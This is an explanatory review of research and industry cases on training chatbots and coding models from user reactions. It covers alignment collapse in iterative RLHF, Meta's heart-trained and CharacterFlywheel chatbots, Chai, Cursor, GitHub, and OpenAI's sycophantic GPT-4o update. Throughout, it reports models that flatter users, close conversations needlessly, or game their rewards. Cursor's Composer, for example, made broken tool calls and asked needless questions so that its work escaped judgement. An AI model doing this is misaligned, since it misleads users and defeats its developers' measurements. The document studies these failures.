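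On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches the researchers could examine. Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, version changes were associated with less variety on all six measures. Only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

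The log analysis tests whether users' messages become less varied after an update, and assumes that training on users' data is the reason. A new version can also be better at coding, refuse more questions or attract different people, and any of these could change what users write about. Messages are also an imperfect record of beliefs, because someone can stop discussing religion with a chatbot without changing their religious beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. An experiment that randomly assigned people to either an updated or an unchanged model would be much more convincing.

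### Refitting the reward model

The loop between the reward model and the language model can also go wrong, even if users' judgements never change. Developers often collect new judgements on the language model's latest answers and use them to refit the reward model, a process called iterative RLHF. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this process can keep steering the language model towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, even though refitting should correct such mistakes.

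Suppose the reward model scores confident-sounding answers too highly. The language model learns to produce more of them, and they fill the next batch of training data, so the reward model then learns mostly from answers like these. If the reward model is too simple to represent what people value, fixing one error can create or preserve another, and the language model shifts toward whatever is now overrated. The researchers call this failure alignment collapse. In their small experiments, it was particularly likely when the reward model had too little capacity, and using a larger one often helped considerably.

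The language model contributes to the problem because ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues describe the two models as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model leads by producing answers, and the reward model follows when it is refitted to them. Accounting for that response would add a second term to the language model's reward, for each answer's effect on the next version of the reward model, but standard training omits this term.

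Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), puts it back. In a simplified form, the language model maximises

$$r(y)-\gamma\,\big(r(y)-U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

where r(y) is the reward model's score for answer y, U(y) is the answer's true value, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor measures how easily training on that answer would change its score. Overrated answers lose points and underrated ones gain them. For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 8 but is worth 3, while an honest answer scores 7 and is worth 7. With γ at 0.5 and the last factor at 1, the flattering answer drops to 5.5 and the honest one wins.

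Developers don't know U(y), so Gauthier and colleagues also propose a "lookahead" variant that compares the reward model's two latest versions. If an answer's score fell at the last refit, the answer was probably overrated and its score may fall further, so the variant discounts that answer when training the language model.

They tested both versions on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, over 500 rounds. In each round, the model wrote eight answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected score. Another copy of the same small model supplied the "human" preferences. The researchers then had a larger model compare answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

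| Comparison with standard iterative RLHF | FPO wins | Standard wins | Ties | FPO share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with access to the simulated preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first version did clearly better, but it had information that a developer would lack. The practical version had only a slight lead, with a p-value of 0.029 on a one-sided test. A two-sided test would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. These comparisons also leave out the original model, so they can't establish that standard training made the language model worse. The clearest example of collapse comes from an artificial problem with ten numerical dimensions, where standard training approached the best answer and then drifted away.

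Gauthier and colleagues test the link between refitting the reward model and retraining the language model, and assume that the preferences used for refitting are sound. FPO depends heavily on that assumption, because U(y) in its formula is in practice whatever the labels measure. If users rate the flattering answer at 8, as Cheng and colleagues' participants might, the gap between r(y) and U(y) disappears and so does the penalty. The language model would then learn to flatter users even with the correction fully applied.

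## Production tests of models trained on user reactions

Gauthier and colleagues used a copy of a small language model in place of human judges. Companies with popular products can use their customers' reactions instead, and several have published results. Meta trained one chatbot on heart reactions and rebuilt another fifteen times, Chai Research used signals from a companionship app, and Cursor retrains its coding models on programmers' responses. These tests involve far more people than the academic experiments. But the companies ran the tests themselves, chose what to report, and mostly measured success by how much people used or liked the product.

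### Hearts on Meta AI

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training reward.

The researchers first tested whether a user's hearts, thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the first day predicted whether that user would still be active in the second week. After adjusting for how heavily people had used the chatbot on the first day, a rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, so they chose hearts. But users give hearts to only 0.1% of replies, so a ten-point rise is enormous. If the rate counts hearts per reply and the link is causal, even the largest gain in their experiment would improve the odds of staying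 by only about 0.02%. The result supports using hearts as a sign that people like the chatbot, but more hearts would not necessarily keep them using it.

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to predict which replies had received a heart. They collected a million replies, each with up to ten turns of the preceding conversation, and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time.

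Hearts come from unrelated conversations rather than from two answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could easily confuse a good reply with a pleasant conversation. To test how much that matters, the researchers split up the answer pairs in an Anthropic dataset and trained on the separate answers. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer dropped by only about 3%. They also scored ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts that Meta had seen in live tests. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation did not guarantee that the scores would be accurate for one that was. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

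Finally, Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward learned from annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to a safety reward. Only the weight on hearts differed. In training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest score, subject to the usual KL penalty.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
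|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts in the live test, compared with the baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score on fixed prompts | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. Per million replies, the baseline received about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The statistical test treated every prompt as independent, but one user can leave dozens of hearts, so the real uncertainty is larger than reported. The aggressive version's 28% gain is large enough to remain convincing despite this. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is less certain, because its reported range of 0.7% to 18.7% already started near zero.

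The helpfulness scores come from the annotator-trained reward model, not from the live test. Han and colleagues report drops of 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because a reward has no natural zero. Helpfulness did fall, but by less than "16%" suggests. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to its answer about 56% of the time. They would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time.

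### Why farewells earned hearts

Training on heart reactions sometimes made the chatbot end a conversation for no good reason. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot partway through a conversation, and the moderate version replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. The moderate version also used "bye" more often than the baseline, but Han and colleagues didn't see it repeat the word turn after turn.

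The cause was in the training data. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, when they have what they came for and are saying thanks. Replies at that point often include farewells, and a reply with "bye" in it was twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. Both the farewell and the heart happened because a satisfied user was leaving, but the reward model could not distinguish this from farewells causing hearts, and the chatbot could produce a farewell at any point. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, which fits the same explanation, since a question keeps a conversation open.

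Farewells probably explain little of the gain in hearts. Even if a reply with "bye" earns hearts at twice the usual rate, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, and the aggressive version gained 28%. Closing phrases without the word "bye" may account for some of the rest. Han and colleagues think the main change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks while their length hardly changed. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

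The reward model had also correctly predicted that users would give more hearts. The mistake was to assume that a heart means the user is satisfied with the reply. More data or a larger reward model might therefore have earned the chatbot more hearts without making it better to talk to. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart score only when the helpfulness score is already high, which would still let the chatbot say goodbye at a sensible moment.

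The study covers only one round of the feedback loop. In a second round, Meta would train the reward model on a log with far more farewells, many of them mid-conversation. The new data would correct the mistake if users ignored the farewells or complained, but would amplify it if users kept giving them hearts out of politeness or amusement. The study can't show which is more likely.

### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

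Meta has run a longer process for its chat characters. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind them. Seven led up to the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed it. Each version went through roughly these steps:

1. Engineers sample conversations from the logs, filter them for privacy and safety, and remove near-duplicates. No character can supply more than 3% of the sample, however popular it is.
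2. Trained annotators compare two possible replies and pick the more engaging one. Some read logged conversations, and others chat with the characters themselves. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases.
3. A reward model learns from the annotators' comparisons. Smaller models learn to predict users' own reactions.
4. Language models write several replies to each sampled message, and the best-scoring reply becomes a training example if its score is high enough.
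5. Engineers train a new chatbot on these examples, starting from Llama 3.1 70B, and then use reinforcement learning to raise its score.
6. The new version goes through offline checks and a seven-day A/B test, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The annotators supplied the main reward. Predicted user reactions were only an extra score for ranking candidate replies in step 4, so CharacterFlywheel, as Meta calls the process, is not a clean test of training on user reactions. Users still shaped it because their conversations supplied the prompts and their engagement in A/B tests helped decide whether a version had succeeded. Those tests were a second layer of selection, in Krueger and colleagues' terms.

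Each version starts from the same Llama model, but small changes can still build up through the data because the new training examples come from conversations with recent versions. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from older versions. The model trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other.

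Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week in which a user was active. Depth is the average total engagement among people who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions after launch improved on the existing model, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth alone can be misleading, because it can rise when a version drives away casual users and leaves only the keen ones in the average. Breadth also rose in the seven successful tests, so that probably isn't what happened.

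Images, as well as better replies, contributed to the gains. Version 9 let users request images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over text alone. In version 10, the chatbot began adding images without being asked, and breadth rose another 2.1%, though that version included other improvements. Nie and colleagues say that the product's overall growth didn't come entirely from its models.

The reward model also went out of date quickly. A version trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from its latest batch of logged conversations, but on only 57.2% from the October batch. For comparisons made while annotators chatted with a character, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, or about chance. Adding the new data restored most of the accuracy. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in the data or harder tasks. Some change in the data is expected in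 a feedback loop, because each new chat model gives annotators different replies to compare.

### The failure of version 12

In version 12's live test, breadth barely changed, rising by 0.05%, and depth fell by 2.9%. Yet on prompts from user traffic, the reward model had preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, above the 50% to 65% that was usual for successful versions.

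On prompts from internal testing, the reward model had scored version 12 above its predecessor only 43.7% of the time, a warning that the new version might be worse. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards kinds of reply that the reward model could not score reliably. This is reward hacking, and it happened even though the reward came mainly from trained annotators. Careful human judgements don't prevent it if a developer optimizes too hard against a model of those judgements.

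They also noticed heavy emoji use in version 12 and changed the annotation guidelines and training data to reduce it. Emojis are unlikely to fully explain version 12's problem, because their use had already jumped in version 11, which gained 18.2% in depth. Users might have enjoyed the first increase and tired of the second, or the cause might have been something nobody measured.

After this failure, Meta treated a win rate above 65% as a danger sign and aimed for about 60%. It also checked whether the results on user traffic and internal traffic disagreed. The next three versions stayed within the limit and improved engagement again, but a threshold based on one bad version and a few good ones may not carry over to another product, or even to a new reward model at Meta. Disagreement between the user and internal results seems the more useful warning, since it doesn't depend on an exact number.

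### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues had hoped to make more use of users' own reactions. In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. They still decided against using these predictions directly in reinforcement learning because they had found four biases that a chatbot could exploit.

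They call one of them delayed feedback. Someone asks for help planning a holiday, the chatbot asks about dates and budget, and the person answers without reacting. Two turns later the chatbot produces a full itinerary, and the person gives it a thumbs-up. The clarifying questions made the itinerary possible, but only the itinerary got a reaction, so the reward model learns to score long, concrete answers above questions. It then favours a chatbot that guesses the details instead of asking for them.

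Ending bias produced the farewells on Meta AI. Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks, compliments and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this bias to the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI added a thumbs-up signal.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs greatly between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the activity alone, but this is little help in choosing between two replies to the same message. The model could even score a reply higher for steering the conversation towards an activity that gets a larger share of positive reactions.

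The last bias comes from the earlier conversation. A user who has been happy for ten turns is likely to react well to the eleventh reply even if it is mediocre. The reward models gave too much weight to signs that the user was already satisfied and too little to the latest reply.

Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, so training on them biases a model towards closing. Training on continuation has the opposite bias, because the final reply counts as a failure even when it answered the question perfectly. Combining the two signals could cancel some of this error, but only if the developer weights them correctly.

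In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the increase to the conversation history. Language models imitate the style of earlier turns, and the training prompts contained conversations in which earlier replies used emojis. One version's style can thus pass to the next through the prompts, even when the developer has removed it from the reward.

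Imitation is a better explanation for why the emojis were there than for why they more than doubled. The reward model's input still included the cheerful sentences that usually come with emojis. If it scored those sentences higher, training could have increased both. Repeating the run with emojis also removed from the prompts would help separate the two explanations. Either way, developers can't stop a feature from becoming more common just by hiding it from the reward model.

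### Conversation length and retention at Chai

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, tried many of the same signals earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model that is small by today's standards, and trained reward models on logged conversations. They counted a reply as good if the user kept talking, didn't ask for another version, or gave it enough stars.

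The chatbot wrote four possible replies each time, and the reward model picked the one to send. Irvine and colleagues didn't retrain the chatbot on the results, so the test covered only the selection half of a preference feedback loop. They planned to close the loop by updating the chatbot and the reward model in turn. Selection alone lengthened conversations by up to 70%, and the effect grew steadily with the amount of data used to train the reward model.

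The most useful experiment lasted 30 days and gave each reward model its own group of new users. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for another reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
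| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Of the three approaches, rewarding continuation alone produced the longest conversations and the smallest gain in retention. Rewarding replies that users didn't reject barely lengthened conversations but produced twice the gain in retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 percentage points each, so this difference is unlikely to be noise.

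*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) describes a similar pattern among users of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. Users with the longest conversations came back less often, and the most frequent visitors had shorter conversations. This is only a correlation, and some people may have tried Zo for one long evening out of curiosity. Chai's result is stronger because different groups of users got different reward models.

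About 84% of the star ratings Chai collected were four stars, the maximum, so a top rating carried little information. Training the reward model to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, give or take about 2.5 points, while training it to predict at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding replies that people disliked apparently helped more than seeking the ones they rated highest.

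### Programmers' responses to code

Developers of coding tools have found reward hacking in models trained on programmers' reactions. Programmers react by accepting or ignoring a suggestion, and later by keeping or deleting the code. The developers found reward hacking even though these reactions should be harder to win with style than a heart reaction, since a cheerful tone can't make a broken program run.

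Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jain explains its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model does best to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on what the model can suggest next. After training on users' responses, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted the remaining ones at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The model mostly learned to leave programmers alone when it had nothing useful to offer, which is a real improvement for anyone who finds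 wrong suggestions distracting.

Acceptance is a flawed reward because the easiest suggestions to accept, such as a closing bracket, are often worth the least. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that the company originally optimized its Copilot tool for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realized that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and keep. A new model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

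GitHub also encountered reward hacking when an early version of its model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote overlong completions padded with comments. The company added a penalty for needless comments. The reward was based on the quality, relevance and helpfulness of the code. The padding is therefore evidence that training for a product can go wrong, but not that users' reactions caused it.

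Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses in addition to more conventional training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the main reinforcement learning happens in simulated coding sessions, with extra rewards for style, communication and sensible use of tools. The company adds new rewards when it notices odd habits in the model, such as leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments. In the additional stage, which Jackson and colleagues call real-time RL, Cursor collects billions of tokens from real use, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and runs a set of tests before release.

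In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, training on user reactions made the agent's edits stay in the code 2.28% more often and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The trained version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the improvement. At Chai, adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Jackson and colleagues report two reward hacks. In one, Composer sometimes called a tool incorrectly, for instance when trying to read a file, and Cursor discarded those examples as invalid. A broken call on a hard task therefore avoided the risk of a penalty for failing it, and such calls became more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

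Composer's other hack, which was harder to spot, was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits, and when it only asked a question, there was no edit to judge. It asked more and more questions, and its rate of editing began to fall sharply. Some of the questions were probably sensible, so this kind of hack is hard to catch in any single conversation. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

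Meta found that its thumbs-up signal gave clarifying questions too little credit, whereas Cursor's reward protected them too much. Both problems came from how the developer treated replies that received no reaction. Meta's reward models learned to rate these replies below ones with a thumbs-up, while Cursor's reward made them safer than a bad edit. Neither signal depended much on whether asking a question was the right thing to do.

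Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but easier to catch, because people trying to finish their work notice when a tool stops helping. This is plausible for code but less convincing for a chatbot that exploits the reward by being pleasant. Even at Cursor, the company's monitoring revealed the missing edits, rather than widespread complaints from users.

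Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the practice as continuing in 2026, with improved versions released several times a day. At that pace, a few months of training would include hundreds of rounds, more than in any of the experiments with people. Comparing the current model with a copy that stopped learning from users months ago would be very informative, but Cursor's accounts include only comparisons over shorter steps.

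### Users or annotators

Developers have a reasonable argument for learning from users. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, judge other people's conversations, and, as Han and colleagues point out, may not share the goals of the people who use the product. Jackson and colleagues make a related point about simulated users, which is that a person using a computer is much harder to simulate than the computer itself.

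In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend provide evidence that users notice things automated judges miss. They took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had complained about an answer, and asked language models to improve the answer with and without seeing the complaint. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem 70% of the time without the complaint and 89% with it. For a small Qwen model, the figures were 26% and 53%.

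The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision based on the complaint had fixed the problem. A stronger Gemini model, acting as judge, preferred that revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions, and 54% of the time when the Qwen model had. Because the judge often failed to pick the better revision, a developer who relied on it could wrongly conclude that user feedback was useless.

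Don-Yehiya and colleagues used another language model to classify whether each problem was fixed, and on the real conversations its labels agreed only weakly with a human check. They also tested 2,000 answers to which they had deliberately added an error. These results are more trustworthy because the agreement was strong. Complaints again raised the share of errors fixed, from 86% to 96% for the larger model and from 43% to 78% for the smaller one.

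The feedback consisted of written complaints, and the researchers kept only those that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which was a little under half. A developer can learn far more from "You forgot the filter, so this deletes every account" than from a heart reaction. The study is good evidence for reading what users write, but much weaker evidence for training on taps and clicks.

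Reactions also come from an unrepresentative group of users. Users put hearts on only 0.1% of replies, so a few people in a few kinds of conversation supply most of the signal. On Meta AI, those conversations were often about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A model trained on hearts may fit these people well but everyone else poorly. Annotators, by contrast, judge whatever sample the developer gives them.

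Even a representative group of users might not be the best judge of its own conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena's voters rewarded agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims far more than the paid workers who labeled hh-rlhf did. This supports the developers' claim that annotators don't represent users, but it also suggests that the annotators gave the safer training signal in these conversations.

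A single annotator's judgement is a noisy standard, though, because what counts as an engaging reply is largely a matter of taste. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each comparison in a set. Training raised the reward models' accuracy only from about 59% to 60% when they were tested against one randomly chosen annotator, but from about 67% to 71% on comparisons where all three agreed.

The developers' argument is strongest when users can check the result. A programmer who keeps an edit for a week learns something about it that an annotator couldn't. The argument is weakest when the reward reflects a pleasant feeling at the end of a conversation, which is when Meta's heart reactions were most common.

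### What a week of engagement can measure

The seven-day tests of CharacterFlywheel are good evidence that people used most new versions more than the old ones during that week, but they don't measure whether people were later glad they had. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, which an engagement figure would not show.

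Novelty can also affect the results of a week-long test. Users may enjoy a new tone or spontaneous pictures for a few days and then get bored, or may need more than a week to discover what a better model can do. Retention over a month, which Chai measured, is a better metric, but it still counts everyone who comes back as a success, including people who would rather use the app less. Random assignment gives a valid comparison only if the groups don't affect one another, which is hard to guarantee when they share a platform and a training log.

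*AIGQ* (2026) describes a language model that suggests searches on the homepage of Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and is updated daily using clicks. A ten-day test compared the system with and without the daily updates, and the click-through rate was consistently higher with them. This is direct evidence that repeatedly training on clicks raises the click-through rate. But because clicks were also the reward, the test can't show that the suggestions became more useful. A separate 30-day test of the whole system found 10.3% more orders and 3.7% higher seven-day retention, but it didn't isolate the effect of the daily updates.

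Users can also respond to a better model by asking it for harder things. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example of two email-writing models, each used by 100 people who start with a routine request. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The old model's drafts are mostly generic, so most of its users make another routine request. The new model's drafts are mostly excellent, so most of its users trust it with a difficult email next. The models are equally reliable on routine requests, but the new one succeeds on 70% of difficult emails and the old one on only 30%. Because the new model gets many more difficult requests, its success rate in the second round is 72%, compared with 83% for the old model, and a company that chose between them by overall success rate would keep the worse model.

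If that success rate were also the training reward, a model could raise it by discouraging difficult requests, without getting better at anything. Composer moved in this direction when it asked extra questions, which let it avoid risky edits. Li recommends that companies report what users asked for and how well each model did on each kind of task, alongside the overall figure. Han and colleagues did part of this when they broke down the change in hearts by type of conversation and found the largest gains in role-play and companionship.

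## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trouble with training on user reactions reached the general public in late April 2025, when the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic. It published two explanations, and journalists later reported details of the internal decisions.

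### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It expected a fairly subtle change and published little about it. By the weekend, users were posting examples of absurd praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that ChatGPT told a user who asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. OpenAI also acknowledged that the model had validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

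By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Such a change works quickly because it requires no retraining, but the model keeps the habits it learned in training. On Monday 28 April OpenAI began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune quoted a Tuesday afternoon post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would probably follow that day. By late Tuesday everyone had the older model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

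OpenAI published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the same day. The company said it had adjusted the model's default personality, relied too much on short-term feedback, and given too little thought to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It published a much fuller account on 2 May.

### How the balance of rewards changed

OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added the reward based on thumbs ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

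An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give an honest answer or a flattering one, and the honest answer's total reward is higher by 1. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, training reduces the flattering answer to about 2% of the output. Now suppose three changes to the training each take 0.4 off the honest answer's lead:

| Changes included | Honest answer's lead | Share of flattering answers |
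|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2% |
| Any one | 0.6 | 8% |
| Any two | 0.2 | 31% |
| All three | −0.2 | 69% |

A team that tried the changes one at a time would see flattery rise from 2% to 8%, but only if it measured flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The obvious experiment would train two copies of the model that differ only in that signal and compare how often they flatter people. OpenAI says it usually tests adjustments separately before combining them, so it probably already had models close to the ones needed. The rollback doesn't isolate the signal's effect because it removed every change at once. Relevant records may still come out through the courts or regulators. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents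 on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

The thumbs reward may not explain all of the flattery. Altman complained at the time about "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a March update known internally as GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, something else had made GG flatter people.

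User preferences had probably entered the training earlier by another route. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima, researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on the users' choices. The Journal, as quoted by ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, gives the internal name as "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Prerelease versions trained heavily on these choices showed little improvement in OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, although the finished model was very popular. That is roughly what one would expect if users' choices mostly taught the model to be pleasant.

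In its first statement, OpenAI said it ordinarily uses thumbs ratings to teach its models, but in its second it described the reward based on them as an addition. Both could be true if earlier updates used the ratings in a weaker or less direct way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that, on the Monday after the release, staff concluded they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. It seems well established that OpenAI made this error, but not how much of it came from thumbs ratings.

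### Approval as a reward and as a test

Before the release, OpenAI put the model through its usual checks. Automated tests measured abilities such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests mainly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests. Experienced staff talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small share of users tried it in an A/B test.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report that engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of those versions, users preferred the answers from one called HH and were more likely to come back the next day after using it.

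The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told The New York Times, however, that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI dismissed a correct diagnosis, not just the kind of vague unease that most companies would dismiss when the numbers look good.

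OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. It had used user approval twice, as a reward in training and as the evidence that outweighed the testers' doubts. The A/B test measured thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Once training on thumbs-ups has made a model praise users more, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record the praise as an improvement. The test could still have caught other faults, such as slow or broken answers.

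Choosing one version from several candidates added the second layer of selection that Krueger and colleagues warned about, because the version with the best approval and return rates would tend to be a flattering one.

An independent measure of sycophancy could have settled the conflict between the testers' judgment and the A/B test results. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already included a rule against flattering users, and its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made any of that work part of its release process.

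The case covers only one update, in which OpenAI trained on some of users' reactions to earlier models and people then reacted to the result. OpenAI withdrew HH after a few days, so nobody knows whether retraining on its ratings would have produced more flattery or whether users would have tired of it. The case is good evidence of distortion in a live product, but it gives little support to claims about amplification over many rounds and none to claims about preference drift.

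### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported

In its two statements OpenAI said that it would:

- give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting and using feedback;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process;
- let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch, even if the A/B tests look good;
- take hands-on testing more seriously, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release;
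- give users more control over ChatGPT's personality;
- announce small updates and their known limitations.

The change in how OpenAI uses feedback is the most relevant to the loop and the least documented. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published that August, reported that the company had changed its use of feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but gave no weights or methods. OpenAI also said it still looked at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that people come back to a useful product. However, people may also return to a product because it flatters them, as participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were inclined to do.

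For GPT-5, which came out the same month, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a training reward, so the primary signal was no longer the only check on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of prompts, against 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning model (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

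These are large improvements, and the live figures make it unlikely that GPT-5 had only learned to pass a fixed test. But OpenAI doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the training reward also produced the results. If it did, the model could have learned kinds of flattery that the grader overlooks. The comparison also starts from the GPT-4o of that summer, and there are no matching scores for HH, GG or earlier versions. Those scores would show when the flattery began and how much the April update added.

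Outside evidence also suggests that newer models have improved. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in mental health crises and 77 variants of AI models. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but sometimes still struggled with less obvious ones, such as role-play about suicide. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes a study from City University of New York and King's College London, which found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. This evidence mostly concerns people in danger, so it reveals little about whether ChatGPT still overpraises something like a business plan.

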